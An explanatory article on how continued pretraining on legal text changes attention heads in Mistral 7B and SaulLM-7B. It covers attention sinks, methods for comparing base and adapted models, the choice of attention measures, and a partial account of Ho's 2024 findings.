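# How continued pretraining on a domain corpus changes attention in a general-purpose language model

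## What continued pretraining changes and how attention heads work

A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a huge, mixed collection of writing. Continued pretraining trains the model further on new raw text, with the same objective. Developers often take that text from a single field, such as law, medicine or mathematics. The general-purpose model they start with is the base model, and the result is the adapted model.

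Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) built the legal model SaulLM-7B from Mistral 7B, a general model with about seven billion parameters (the learned numbers in its matrices). They trained it further on about 30 billion tokens, or word pieces, most of them from US, EU and UK law. Attention heads are the units that determine which earlier words a model draws on. Does training on that much legal text change which words they select, and would such a change be good or bad?

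A lawyer who reads "consideration" in a contract looks for what each side gave in exchange. Legal training might similarly lead attention heads to draw more on legally important words. It might also make them worse at handling ordinary text, or change attention without affecting the model's answers. Ho (2024), in *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations*, measured attention in this pair of models and found small, uneven shifts, often away from the legal terms. Interpreting this result requires knowing what an attention weight is and what can change it.

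### Inside a layer

Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mistral 7B*, 2023). A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. In Ho's test sentences, "retrenchment" becomes "ret", "rench" and "ment". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token's vector separately. This design goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Each part adds its result to the token's vector, so the earlier contents remain in the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel,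 from which a layer can pick up only what the token's initial vector and the earlier layers have put there.

Each layer of Mistral 7B has 32 attention heads, for a total of 1,024 in the model. The heads in a layer work in parallel. Elhage and colleagues show that the layer's attention output is exactly the sum of what each head would add alone, so it makes sense to study heads one by one.

A head has four matrices. Write $x_i$ for the vector of the token at position $i$. The head first computes a query for that token, and a key and a value for every token $j$ that it might draw on:

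$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The query represents what position $i$ seeks, the key what position $j$ offers, and the value the information that will actually travel, in the wording of the monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026). The head then scores each pair, turns the scores into attention weights, and adds up the values in proportion:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

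Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large, where $d_k$ is the number of components in each query and key vector (128 in Mistral 7B). If those components behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so a typical unscaled score would have a magnitude of about 11. With scores that large, the softmax would give nearly all the attention weight to one token, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would leave almost no gradient for training.

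The causal mask $M$ is zero for the current and earlier tokens and minus infinity for later ones, which makes the attention weights of later tokens exactly zero. This keeps the model from using the next token while it learns to predict it. Mistral 7B also limits attention to a window of 4,096 tokens, so information from outside the window can arrive only by passing through several layers.

The middle formula, the softmax, makes the weights for each token sum to one. For example, three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the first score rises, to 3, the weights become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third tokens each lose more than half of their attention although their own scores stayed the same. A head's attention to a legal term can therefore fall simply because another token's score went up.

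$W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions a head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it carries and how it writes the result into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. Legal training could therefore change what a head carries without changing its attention weights. In Mistral 7B, the 32 query heads in each layer share only 8 sets of keys and values, so a change to one key matrix alters the attention scores of four heads at once.

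### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. The surplus weight usually goes to the first token, often a special marker for the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink as a token that receives a disproportionate amount of attention but carries little meaning.

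*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of its attention on average. By that standard, 97.49% of Mistral 7B's heads had a sink on natural text, and the subject of the text had a negligible effect. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of all attention went to the start marker in a typical prompt to the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

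Barbero and colleagues argue that this apparent waste is useful. For example, one head in Google's Gemma 7B responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest of those they plotted. A large attention weight on such a small vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so the sink effectively turns the head off when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

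*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker, at a single trigger token, and zero at every other position. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever the output should be zero. If it attended to ordinary tokens at those positions, its value matrix would have to map them to zero, and the model could not then output their average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at some position. The task can be solved without a sink if softmax is replaced with a function whose weights need not sum to one.

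The benefit may also come from limiting how much attention blends tokens' vectors together. Repeated blending in a deep model can make the vectors too alike to be useful. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the start marker.

Ran-Milo discusses a head in Llama 2 7B, taken from earlier work by Guo and colleagues, that attends to many different tokens in computer code but concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia text. The head's parameters are the same in both cases, but its attention differs because attention weights are computed anew for each text. A base model may well contain heads that are dormant on ordinary prose but become active on statutes, even before any legal training.

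Sinks also distort comparisons of attention before and after training. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the first token, and training lowers that to 0.75. The other tokens' combined share rises from 0.20 to 0.25, a 25% increase, and attention to the legal terms among them rises too, even if the head has acquired no preference for them. Small details of set-up can distort the comparison far more. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral 7B v0.3, a later version than the v0.1 behind SaulLM-7B. With the start marker, 87% of its heads had a first-token sink, and without it only 2% did. In Llama 3.1 8B, omitting the marker had little effect (94% with it, 89% without).

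Su and colleagues describe newer model designs that weaken attention sinks, for instance by adding a gate that can shut a head off directly. Mistral 7B and SaulLM-7B, however, both use the ordinary softmax.

### Two routes to a changed attention pattern

Leave aside the scaling and the treatment of word order, and a head's score for a pair of tokens is $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$. Call the product of the two matrices $A$. Training can change $A$, and it can change the vectors that arrive from below. To a first approximation the score moves by

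$$\Delta s_{ij} \approx x_i\,(\Delta A)\,x_j^\top + (\Delta x_i)\,A\,x_j^\top + x_i\,A\,(\Delta x_j)^\top$$

The first term is the direct route, in which training changes the head's own query and key matrices. Ho has this route in mind when he treats attention scores as an indicator of what legal training did, since that training updates those matrices. The other two terms are the indirect route, in which training changes what earlier layers write into the residual stream, so the head computes different queries and keys even with the same matrices.

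Elhage and colleagues found a clear example of one head's attention depending on another's output. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a statute has mentioned an "Adjudicating Authority" and the word "Adjudicating" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "Authority" and raises the probability of that word coming next. This works because a head in the layer below has copied information about the preceding token into each token's vector, and the induction head's keys include that information. When there is no match, the induction head attends to the first token and has no effect.

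If further training weakened the lower head, the induction head would find fewer matches and send more attention to the sink. It would show up in measurements as changed, although none of its own parameters had moved. Elhage and colleagues studied small models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, and they did not study continued pretraining. Their work establishes that the indirect route exists, but how much it contributes in a 32-layer model has to be measured.

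The cause of a shift in attention should be easier to find in early layers than in later ones. A first-layer head has little below it except the table of initial token vectors, so a shift in its attention has few possible causes. In a layer-30 head, any of the 29 layers below may also be responsible. A head's parameters can also change without changing its attention. If training raises all of a token's scores by the same amount, the softmax cancels the change and the attention weights stay the same. Evidence of parameter changes therefore can't substitute for evidence of attention changes, or vice versa.

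### Kinds of training and the SaulLM-7B recipe

People often call all further training "fine-tuning", but the differences between three kinds matter here. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict each next token in a large body of raw documents. Instruction fine-tuning comes later and uses instructions paired with good answers to teach the model to respond to requests. Narrow fine-tuning uses a small set of examples of one task or behaviour, such as sorting contract clauses into types. A few thousand near-identical examples may well change a model's attention heads quite differently from billions of tokens of varied prose, so a finding about one kind of training is at best a hint about the others.

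SaulLM-7B went through the first two. Colombo and colleagues gathered 94 billion tokens of legal text. The largest part was 50 billion tokens from the English portion of MultiLegal Pile, an existing collection, followed by 15 billion from FreeLaw and 11 billion of US statutes, opinions and codes. They defined "legal" broadly, including 6 billion tokens of European Parliament text, 5 billion from EDGAR, the US database of company filings, and 4.7 billion from the US patent office. They then removed duplicates, stray page numbers and similar artifacts, along with paragraphs to which a small model trained on clean legal text assigned low probability. About 30 billion tokens remained. Some of the most frequent ten-word sequences in them are boilerplate from patent rejections, so an attention head that adapted to this corpus adapted partly to the standard wording of patent examiners.

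The team also mixed in non-legal text. To limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on new data, they wanted to replay some of Mistral 7B's original training text. Mistral's developers had not disclosed it, so the team substituted material from Wikipedia, StackExchange and GitHub, which made up roughly 2% of the final mix. At this stage they also added two collections of instructions with answers, Super Natural Instruction and FLAN. The resulting model, which Ho calls SaulLM-7B-Base, performed strongly on legal tasks, and Colombo and colleagues suspect that the instruction data explains much of that performance.

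A separate instruction fine-tuning stage then produced SaulLM-7B-Instruct. It used 600,000 general instructions, covering mathematics, code and conversation, along with conversations that an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B wrote about legal documents.

The gains in behaviour were fairly modest. On recent legal documents, SaulLM-7B had a median perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 8.69, compared with 9.20 for Mistral 7B. On LegalBench-Instruct, a set of legal reasoning tasks, SaulLM-7B-Instruct scored 0.61, six points above the best instruction-tuned Mistral. The legal model still scored 0.59 when tuned on general instructions alone, which suggests that continued pretraining produced most of the gain, though the two models had not received the same instructions. The legal model did worse than the general-purpose model on tasks that required deduction more than legal knowledge.

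The SaulLM-7B recipe dates from early 2024. Later that year, in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) trained far larger models on a legal corpus of more than 500 billion tokens. They kept general text at 2% of the mix and made mathematics 5%, to avoid the weaker reasoning of SaulLM-7B. SaulLM-7B is still more convenient for studying attention, because it has the same architecture as Mistral 7B, so each of its 1,024 heads has a counterpart in the base model.

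## How to compare an adapted model's attention with its base model's

Every attention head in SaulLM-7B has a counterpart in Mistral 7B, so researchers can run both models on the same statute and subtract one set of attention weights from the other. Choosing models, texts and controls that make legal training the best explanation for any difference is harder.

### Choosing the pair

The baseline should be the exact checkpoint from which continued pretraining began, not a separately trained model, even one with the same design and dataset. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models many times (50 times for most designs), varying only the random starting parameters. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy, comparing attention weights by cosine similarity, on which identical patterns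 score 1. In one eight-layer model, the average best match dropped from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. These matches were made regardless of head number, and heads with the same number in different copies may have nothing in common.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports a similar result for heads that attend to the previous token. In the Pythia models, these heads formed at predictable times during training but at unpredictable positions in the model.

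Continued pretraining largely avoids this problem because the adapted model starts as a copy of the base model. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) ranks heads by the variance of their attention and finds rank correlations of about 0.96 between stages of a single training run. This is good evidence that heads tend to keep their places, but it doesn't show that they would after training on 30 billion tokens of legal text.

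Finding the exact base model can be hard because developers release several versions of a model under similar names. In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) compared released vision-language models with related text-only models, without assuming that the vision training started from those models. For SaulLM-7B, the right base model is Mistral 7B v0.1, which Ho used. With v0.3, the comparison would also reflect whatever Mistral's developers changed between the two versions.

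The two models' architectures also have to match. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* that models with different numbers of layers and heads have no common unit for comparing heads. They average attention over the heads in each layer and then combine the layers. This makes different model families comparable, but it removes the information about individual heads that is needed here.

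Attention is harder to compare when developers change the tokenizer by adding domain terms to the vocabulary before continued pretraining. If the adapted model's tokenizer keeps "retrenchment" as one token and the base model's splits it into three, the two attention patterns have different sizes and can't be subtracted from each other. Adding up the weights for the pieces of each word helps, but the two models still process inputs of different lengths.

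Finally, the adapted checkpoint should come from before any instruction fine-tuning. Comparing Mistral 7B with SaulLM-7B-Instruct mixes the effects of continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning. Ho compared both SaulLM checkpoints with Mistral 7B, so readers can distinguish the effects of the two stages. The separation is incomplete, though, because Colombo and colleagues included two instruction collections in SaulLM-7B-Base's continued pretraining.

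### Reference run, seeds and test texts

A before-and-after difference in attention doesn't show that legal text caused the change, because restarting training also disturbs the model. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, towards the end of pretraining, and they often raise it again when they resume. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model whose loss rose by as much as 0.1 when it resumed training on the Pile, the collection it had already learned from. With the same schedule and a new collection, SlimPajama, the loss rose by 0.35. More than a quarter of that initial rise, then, didn't require a new kind of text. These figures measure loss rather than attention, but a disturbance that raises the loss probably alters attention as well.

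A reference run separates the two effects. It starts from the same base model and uses the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule, but the text is general and as close as possible to the original training mix. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, did this with the OLMo 2 models, continuing pretraining on mathematics in one run and on general text in another. For each head, they then subtracted the change in the reference run from the change in the mathematics run. They compared parameters, not attention weights, but the design carries over. Let $s_h(M)$ be any score for head $h$ in model $M$, such as its attention to legal terms. The domain effect is

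$$\big[s_h(\text{domain}) - s_h(\text{base})\big] - \big[s_h(\text{reference}) - s_h(\text{base})\big] = s_h(\text{domain}) - s_h(\text{reference})$$

The cleanest estimate of the effect of legal text comes from comparing a model further trained on legal text with one further trained on other text. Subtracting one model's change from the other's cancels the base model's score, so the base model is useful mainly for showing how much both models changed.

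Choi and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on images and text and another on text-only instructions, and tracked the attention sinks in the later layers. The median attention weight on the sink fell from about 60% to 55% in the vision run but stayed at about 64% to 66% in the text-only run. Without the matched text-only run, a reader might have concluded that any further training weakens the sink. The study did not test continued pretraining.

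Nobody outside Mistral can build an exact reference run for SaulLM-7B, because the original training data is secret. A run on public web text would be a reasonable substitute. If even that costs too much, the comparison can show only that attention changed after legal training, not that the legal text caused the change.

One run of each kind is still not enough, because some heads will shift by chance. Repeating both runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the training text, shows how large these chance shifts are. Attention should vary far less across the repeats than across Bali and colleagues' models, which started from different random parameters, but this is only an expectation.

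A check that takes less compute estimates the noise from the test texts. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks heads separately on non-overlapping subsets of the same dataset, then uses the disagreement between those rankings as a baseline for differences between tasks. With 1,024 heads, a few will always appear to have changed a lot on the texts used to select them, so researchers can similarly split their statutes into two halves, pick the most-changed heads on one half and check whether they also stand out on the other.

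The test set should include general texts as well as domain texts. If a head's attention to nouns rises by the same amount on statutes and on recipes, continued pretraining changed the head, but the change is not specific to legal text. The texts should also be new to both models and similar in length. Bali and colleagues found that the similarity of heads across their models fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so comparing long statutes with short recipes could make an effect of length look like an effect of domain.

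The amount of text also matters. Ho used seven passages, while Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention in the small model GPT-2 over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia.

### Recording the attention weights

Both models should receive the same tokens, with no chat formatting and the same treatment of the start marker, since leaving it out can remove most first-token sinks. The comparison should also account for how each model was trained. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks form regardless of how pretraining handles the start marker, but that always placing it first affects how a model forms them. Continued pretraining that packs documents differently from the original pretraining might therefore move the sink, whatever their subject.

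Both models should read the same text, fixed in advance. If each writes its own continuation, the two soon attend to different words. Even a single model's attention depends on whether it is reading a given text or generating its own. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) scored how evenly Meta's translation model NLLB-200 spread its attention over the content words of the source sentence. The score was 70.7% when the model read a correct translation and 53.8% when it produced its own.

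The fast attention routines that most software uses never store the full set of attention weights, so researchers have to switch to a slower version that does. A single 1,000-token text gives about half a billion nonzero weights across Mistral 7B's 1,024 heads, so it makes sense to compute the measures as each text is processed and keep only the totals for each head. A good first test is to compare the base model with itself, which should give differences of zero.

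### Four measures

Attention share is the most direct measure for a question about legal terms. Vig and Belinkov defined it for parts of speech. For a head $h$ and a set of marked tokens $C$, it is

$$P_h(C) = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x_j \in C]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over the texts, $i$ over the tokens that attend and $j$ over the tokens that receive attention. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[x_j \in C]$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 otherwise. One of GPT-2's heads gave 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with a mean of 21% over all heads. Ho marked legal concepts instead of nouns and subtracted Mistral 7B's share of attention to them from SaulLM-7B's.

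A head may give a legal concept a high share of its attention simply because of the concept's position in the text, not its meaning. Vig and Belinkov describe a head that attends to the previous token almost regardless of content, yet had the highest agreement of any head with grammatical relations (42%), because neighbouring words are so often grammatically related. The share also rises when more tokens are marked, or when the marked tokens occur earlier, so that more tokens can attend to them. Comparing two models on the same text holds these factors constant, but comparing a two-word concept with a ten-word one does not.

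The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole attention patterns, so nobody has to decide in advance which tokens matter. The weights that one token gives to itself and to earlier tokens form a row. For each row, the divergence of the adapted model from the base model is

$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^{\text{base}}_{ij} \ln \frac{\alpha^{\text{base}}_{ij}}{\alpha^{\text{adapted}}_{ij}}$$

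This measure is zero when the two models' attention rows are identical, and it grows as the adapted model puts less attention on tokens that the base model weighted heavily. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) averages it over the rows of each text and then over texts to get one number per head. The study used models fine-tuned on single tasks, such as translation and sentiment classification, and did not test continued pretraining. The layer averages ran from about 7 to 10 in Llama 3.2 1B, but only from 0 to 1 in Llama 2 7B.

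Those first values are very large. If a base head gives all its attention to one token, a divergence of 7 means that the fine-tuned head gives that token less than 0.1%. Changes of this size may well involve the sink, which the formula counts like any other token. KL divergence is therefore limited for the present question, because it measures how much a pattern changed but not whether the legal terms gained or lost attention.

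Attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

It is zero when all the attention goes to one token and reaches its maximum, $\ln i$, when attention is even over $i$ tokens. A fall in entropy after legal training would mean more concentrated attention, but entropy is blind to the target. A head that moves 60% of its attention from "notice" to a comma can keep exactly the same entropy. (Ho also reports an entropy, along with skewness and kurtosis, but these describe the distribution of shifts across heads.)

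The fourth measure is the correlation of head scores across models. Each head gets a score, such as its attention share for legal terms or a retrieval score. The researcher ranks the 1,024 heads in each model by that score and computes the Spearman correlation of the two rankings. A high correlation means that mostly the same heads stand out before and after training. It doesn't measure changes in the overall level of attention, so if every head's attention to legal terms fell by half, the correlation would still be 1. It can also miss important exceptions, since a dozen heads could swap roles with little effect on the correlation.

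### Why the treatment of sinks matters

Suppose one token can attend to eight others: a sink with a score of 3, two tokens of a legal concept with scores of 1, and five other tokens with scores of 0. The exponentials are 20.09 for the sink, 5.44 for the two concept tokens together and 5 for the rest. The total is 30.52, so the concept's share of the attention is 5.44 / 30.52, or 17.8%.

If training raises the sink's score to 3.5 and changes nothing else, the sink's exponential becomes 33.12, the total becomes 43.55, and the concept's share drops to 12.5%. A researcher who counts every token would report that the head's attention to the concept fell by about 30%. Excluding the sink and renormalising the rest would show no change, because the concept's share would be 5.44 / 10.44, or 52.1%, both before and after training.

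| Measure | Sink score 3 | Sink score 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on the sink | 65.8% | 76.0% |
| Concept share, all tokens | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Concept share, sink excluded | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Entropy, all tokens | 1.27 | 0.99 |
| Entropy, sink excluded | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| KL divergence from the first pattern, all tokens | 0 | 0.026 |

Both researchers would be right, because the head draws less on the concept than before but its preference among ordinary tokens hasn't changed. The second figure is a better measure of whether legal training taught a head to favour legal terms, because a sink mostly holds surplus attention. Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token for a similar reason, after finding that it received 57% of GPT-2's attention on average and over 97% in some heads.

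Excluding the sink can also mislead. If the sink's score rose to 8, the concept would get less than 0.2% of the head's attention, yet its share with the sink excluded would still be 52.1%. The head would be almost inactive, but this measure wouldn't show it. When computing entropy, Vig and Belinkov dealt with this problem by leaving out any token that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token. It is safest to report the sink's weight and the concept's share both with and without the sink.

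KL divergence allows an exact split. Let $p$ be the base model's row and $q$ the adapted model's, let $p_s$ and $q_s$ be their weights on the sink, and let $p'$ and $q'$ be the same rows with the sink removed and the rest renormalised. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \underbrace{p_s \ln\frac{p_s}{q_s} + (1-p_s)\ln\frac{1-p_s}{1-q_s}}_{\text{sink against everything else}} + (1-p_s)\,\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,q')$$

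In the example, all of the 0.026 comes from the first part. Reporting the two parts separately can distinguish a stronger attention sink from a real change in what a head selects.

Punctuation poses the same problem. Suppose one of the five other tokens is a comma, and training raises its score from 0 to 2. With only the sink excluded, the concept's share drops from 52.1% to 32.3%. With punctuation excluded too, the share stays at 57.6%. Ho excluded both, which is defensible, but in a statute a semicolon may separate one condition from the next, so attention to punctuation can be useful.

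In long documents, excluding the first token may not remove all the attention sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that appear much later in a text, for example at tokens 1,120 and 2,768 in the reasoning model DeepSeek-14B. These tokens behave like any others up to layer 22, then become sinks. Small base models show little or no sign of these later sinks, so they are probably a minor concern for Mistral 7B, but anyone studying a larger legal model should check for them before deciding which tokens to exclude.

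In Mutisya and Mugane's translation experiment, removing the end marker, language tags and punctuation more than doubled the gap between the two conditions' evenness scores, from 8 points (36.7% versus 28.7%) to 16.9. The exact figures deserve some caution, since the preprint puts the content words' share of the original attention at 9–17% in one place and 30–35% in another. The experiment also measured attention from a translation to its source sentence, a kind of attention Mistral 7B doesn't have. But filtering can change the gap in other attention comparisons in the same way, so a comparison that doesn't report its treatment of sinks and punctuation is close to uninterpretable.

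### Averaging over a layer

With 1,024 heads to report on, researchers often give one mean per layer, as Ho does. Opposite shifts within a layer then cancel out. If 16 heads in a layer each gain 5 percentage points of attention to legal terms and the other 16 each lose 5, the layer's mean shift is zero, although every head has changed. Averaging also makes a large change in a single head look small. If one head gains 32 points and the other 31 don't change, the layer's mean rises by only 1 point.

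The mean absolute shift, which ignores the sign, prevents cancellation:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{h=1}^{32} \big|P_h^{\text{adapted}}(C) - P_h^{\text{base}}(C)\big|$$

It would be 5 points in the first case. But random variation makes it positive even when training has no systematic effect, so it is hard to interpret without the reference run and the repeated seeds. The same is true of KL divergence, which is never negative. A plot of all 1,024 heads, next to the same plot for the reference run, would be better than either average.

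The order of averaging also affects the result. Vig and Belinkov's formula adds up attention over all texts before dividing, which gives more weight to long texts and, once the sink is excluded, to texts in which the head is active. Computing a share for each text and then averaging the shares gives every text equal weight. The two methods can disagree when a head is dormant on most statutes and active on a few.

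### The method applied to a search model

*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) makes this kind of comparison between Llama 2 7B and RankLLaMA-7B, a version trained to score how relevant a passage is to a search query. That training was narrow fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), not continued pretraining. LoRA freezes the original parameters and learns small additions to them, here in the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, so both models have the same 32 layers of 32 heads.

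Instead of marking single tokens, they marked pairs. A pair could count as a word matching itself elsewhere in the text, as attention to a rare word, or as a token in the passage attending to a token in the query. If $F$ is the set of marked pairs, with pairs that point to the first token left out, the measure for each head is

$$N_h(F) = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in F}\alpha^h_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_{j>0}\alpha^h_{ij}}$$

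where position 0 is the first token. Perlman and colleagues had checked that this token was the only sink in their data. They averaged the measure over 1,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages and subtracted the base model's value from the fine-tuned model's.

The clearest effect was a rise in attention from the passage to the query in layers 8 to 22. Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell from layer 20 on, although individual heads in those layers varied widely. Attention between matching words mostly fell, especially from layer 11 on, which is surprising for a search model because matching words are an obvious sign of relevance. However, the measure counts only identical words, so it would miss heads that had learned to match synonyms. This attention did rise in the last layer, but Perlman and colleagues think the rise is an artefact, because many tokens there attend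 to themselves and every token matches itself.

They also ran a kind of causal test by rewinding the attention parameters of selected layers. The layers that mattered most for ranking, roughly 10 to 18, were largely those where attention to rare words and to the query had risen. Over windows of six layers, the Spearman correlation between the ranking gain and the change in attention was 0.92 for rare words, 0.71 for the query, and 0.37 for matching words.

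The correlation of 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 32-layer model has only 27 such windows and neighbouring ones share five of their six layers. With windows of three or four layers, the correlation was about 0.8. Any pattern that changed most in the middle of the network would score well on this test, and Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational. When they repeated the study on a version of the model trained to rank whole documents, attention to the query again rose in the layers that mattered most, while the other features varied more.

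The study lacks a counterpart to the reference run. Without a copy of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on an unrelated task, we can't tell whether the middle layers shifted because the model was fine-tuned for search or because middle layers shift easily under any fine-tuning. The pair-based measure would suit legal text well. For example, it could track whether a later use of "workman" attends to the clause that defines the word, which is closer to what a lawyer does than giving more attention to "workman" everywhere.

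### A checklist for published comparisons

A comparison of attention before and after continued pretraining deserves more trust the more of these conditions it meets:

- The base model is the adapted model's direct parent, both use the same tokenizer, and the adapted checkpoint comes from before instruction fine-tuning.
- A reference run on general text, with the same schedule and number of tokens, shows how far attention drifts anyway.
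- Repeated runs or separate sets of texts establish a noise level, and the reported shifts exceed it.
- The tests include general as well as domain texts, of similar length and in more than token numbers.
- The authors state how they handled the start marker, other sinks and punctuation, and give the sink's own weight.
- Results for individual heads, or at least mean absolute shifts, accompany any layer averages.
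- Claims about parameters or behaviour rest on separate evidence, not on attention weights alone.

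## What legal training did to attention in Mistral 7B

Ho's comparison of Mistral 7B with the two SaulLM-7B models (JURIX 2024) appears to be the only published study of how legal continued pretraining changes attention weights. For most of the concepts he tested, average attention to the legal terms changed by less than one percentage point in nearly every layer. He also concludes that continued pretraining often drew attention away from legal concepts and made the model less stable, and that instruction fine-tuning partly reversed these effects. His evidence for these conclusions is much weaker than his evidence for the small average shifts.

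### Seven passages and three models

Ho took seven short passages from earlier research on whether language models can recognise legal concepts. Each has one marked phrase that represents a concept, such as a condition, a prohibited action or a role. Six come from Indian statutes, three of them from the Industrial Disputes Act. The seventh describes a theft of tools from a delivery van and gives their value in Czech crowns.

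He ran the passages through Mistral 7B, SaulLM-7B-Base and SaulLM-7B-Instruct. For each of the 1,024 heads, he calculated the shift in attention by subtracting Mistral 7B's attention share for the marked phrase from each legal model's, excluding the first token and punctuation. A shift of +0.02 means the phrase receives two percentage points more of the head's attention in the legal model than in Mistral 7B. The shifts for SaulLM-7B-Base show the effect of continued pretraining, and those for SaulLM-7B-Instruct show the combined effect of continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning.

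The passages are an odd match for SaulLM-7B's training corpus, for which Colombo and colleagues list US, EU, UK and Australian sources but none from India. "Retrenchment", a central term in one passage, is the word India's Industrial Disputes Act uses for dismissing workers for reasons other than discipline. American and British lawyers would more often write "layoff" or "redundancy". If SaulLM-7B gives such a term little extra attention, one reason may be that the term was rare in its training data.

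### The shape of the shifts

For each passage, Ho summarised the 1,024 shifts with three statistics. "Base" stands for SaulLM-7B-Base and "IFT" for SaulLM-7B-Instruct, both compared with Mistral 7B.

| Legal concept | Base, skewness | Base, kurtosis | Base, entropy | IFT, skewness | IFT, kurtosis | IFT, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | −0.33 | 6.32 | 1.38 | +0.39 | 5.44 | 1.52 |
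| Definiendum (a term being defined) | −1.69 | 14.05 | 1.11 | +0.27 | 10.02 | 1.29 |
| Evidence Object | −1.65 | 9.74 | 1.37 | +0.60 | 7.24 | 1.48 |
| Permissible Action | −0.84 | 7.37 | 1.38 | −0.16 | 4.08 | 1.71 |
| Prohibitory Action | +1.14 | 12.35 | 1.27 | +1.33 | 11.43 | 1.29 |
| Role | −0.88 | 6.85 | 1.40 | −0.08 | 6.80 | 1.37 |
| Fact Elements | −0.77 | 5.55 | 1.61 | −0.23 | 5.06 | 1.63 |

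Write $d_h$ for the shift of head $h$, $\bar d$ for the mean of the 1,024 shifts and $s$ for their standard deviation. Then

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_h \Big(\frac{d_h-\bar d}{s}\Big)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_h \Big(\frac{d_h-\bar d}{s}\Big)^4$$

Cubing deviations from the mean keeps their signs and gives the large ones the most weight, so negative skewness means the most extreme heads lie mostly below the mean. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, which removes the signs, so it measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme heads on either side. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, or 0 under a convention that subtracts 3. Ho doesn't state which convention he used, but all his values are higher than a normal distribution's under both.

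He computed the entropy by sorting the shifts into 11 bins and taking $-\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$, where $p_b$ is the fraction of heads in bin $b$. The entropy is zero if all heads fall into one bin and about 2.4 if they are spread evenly.

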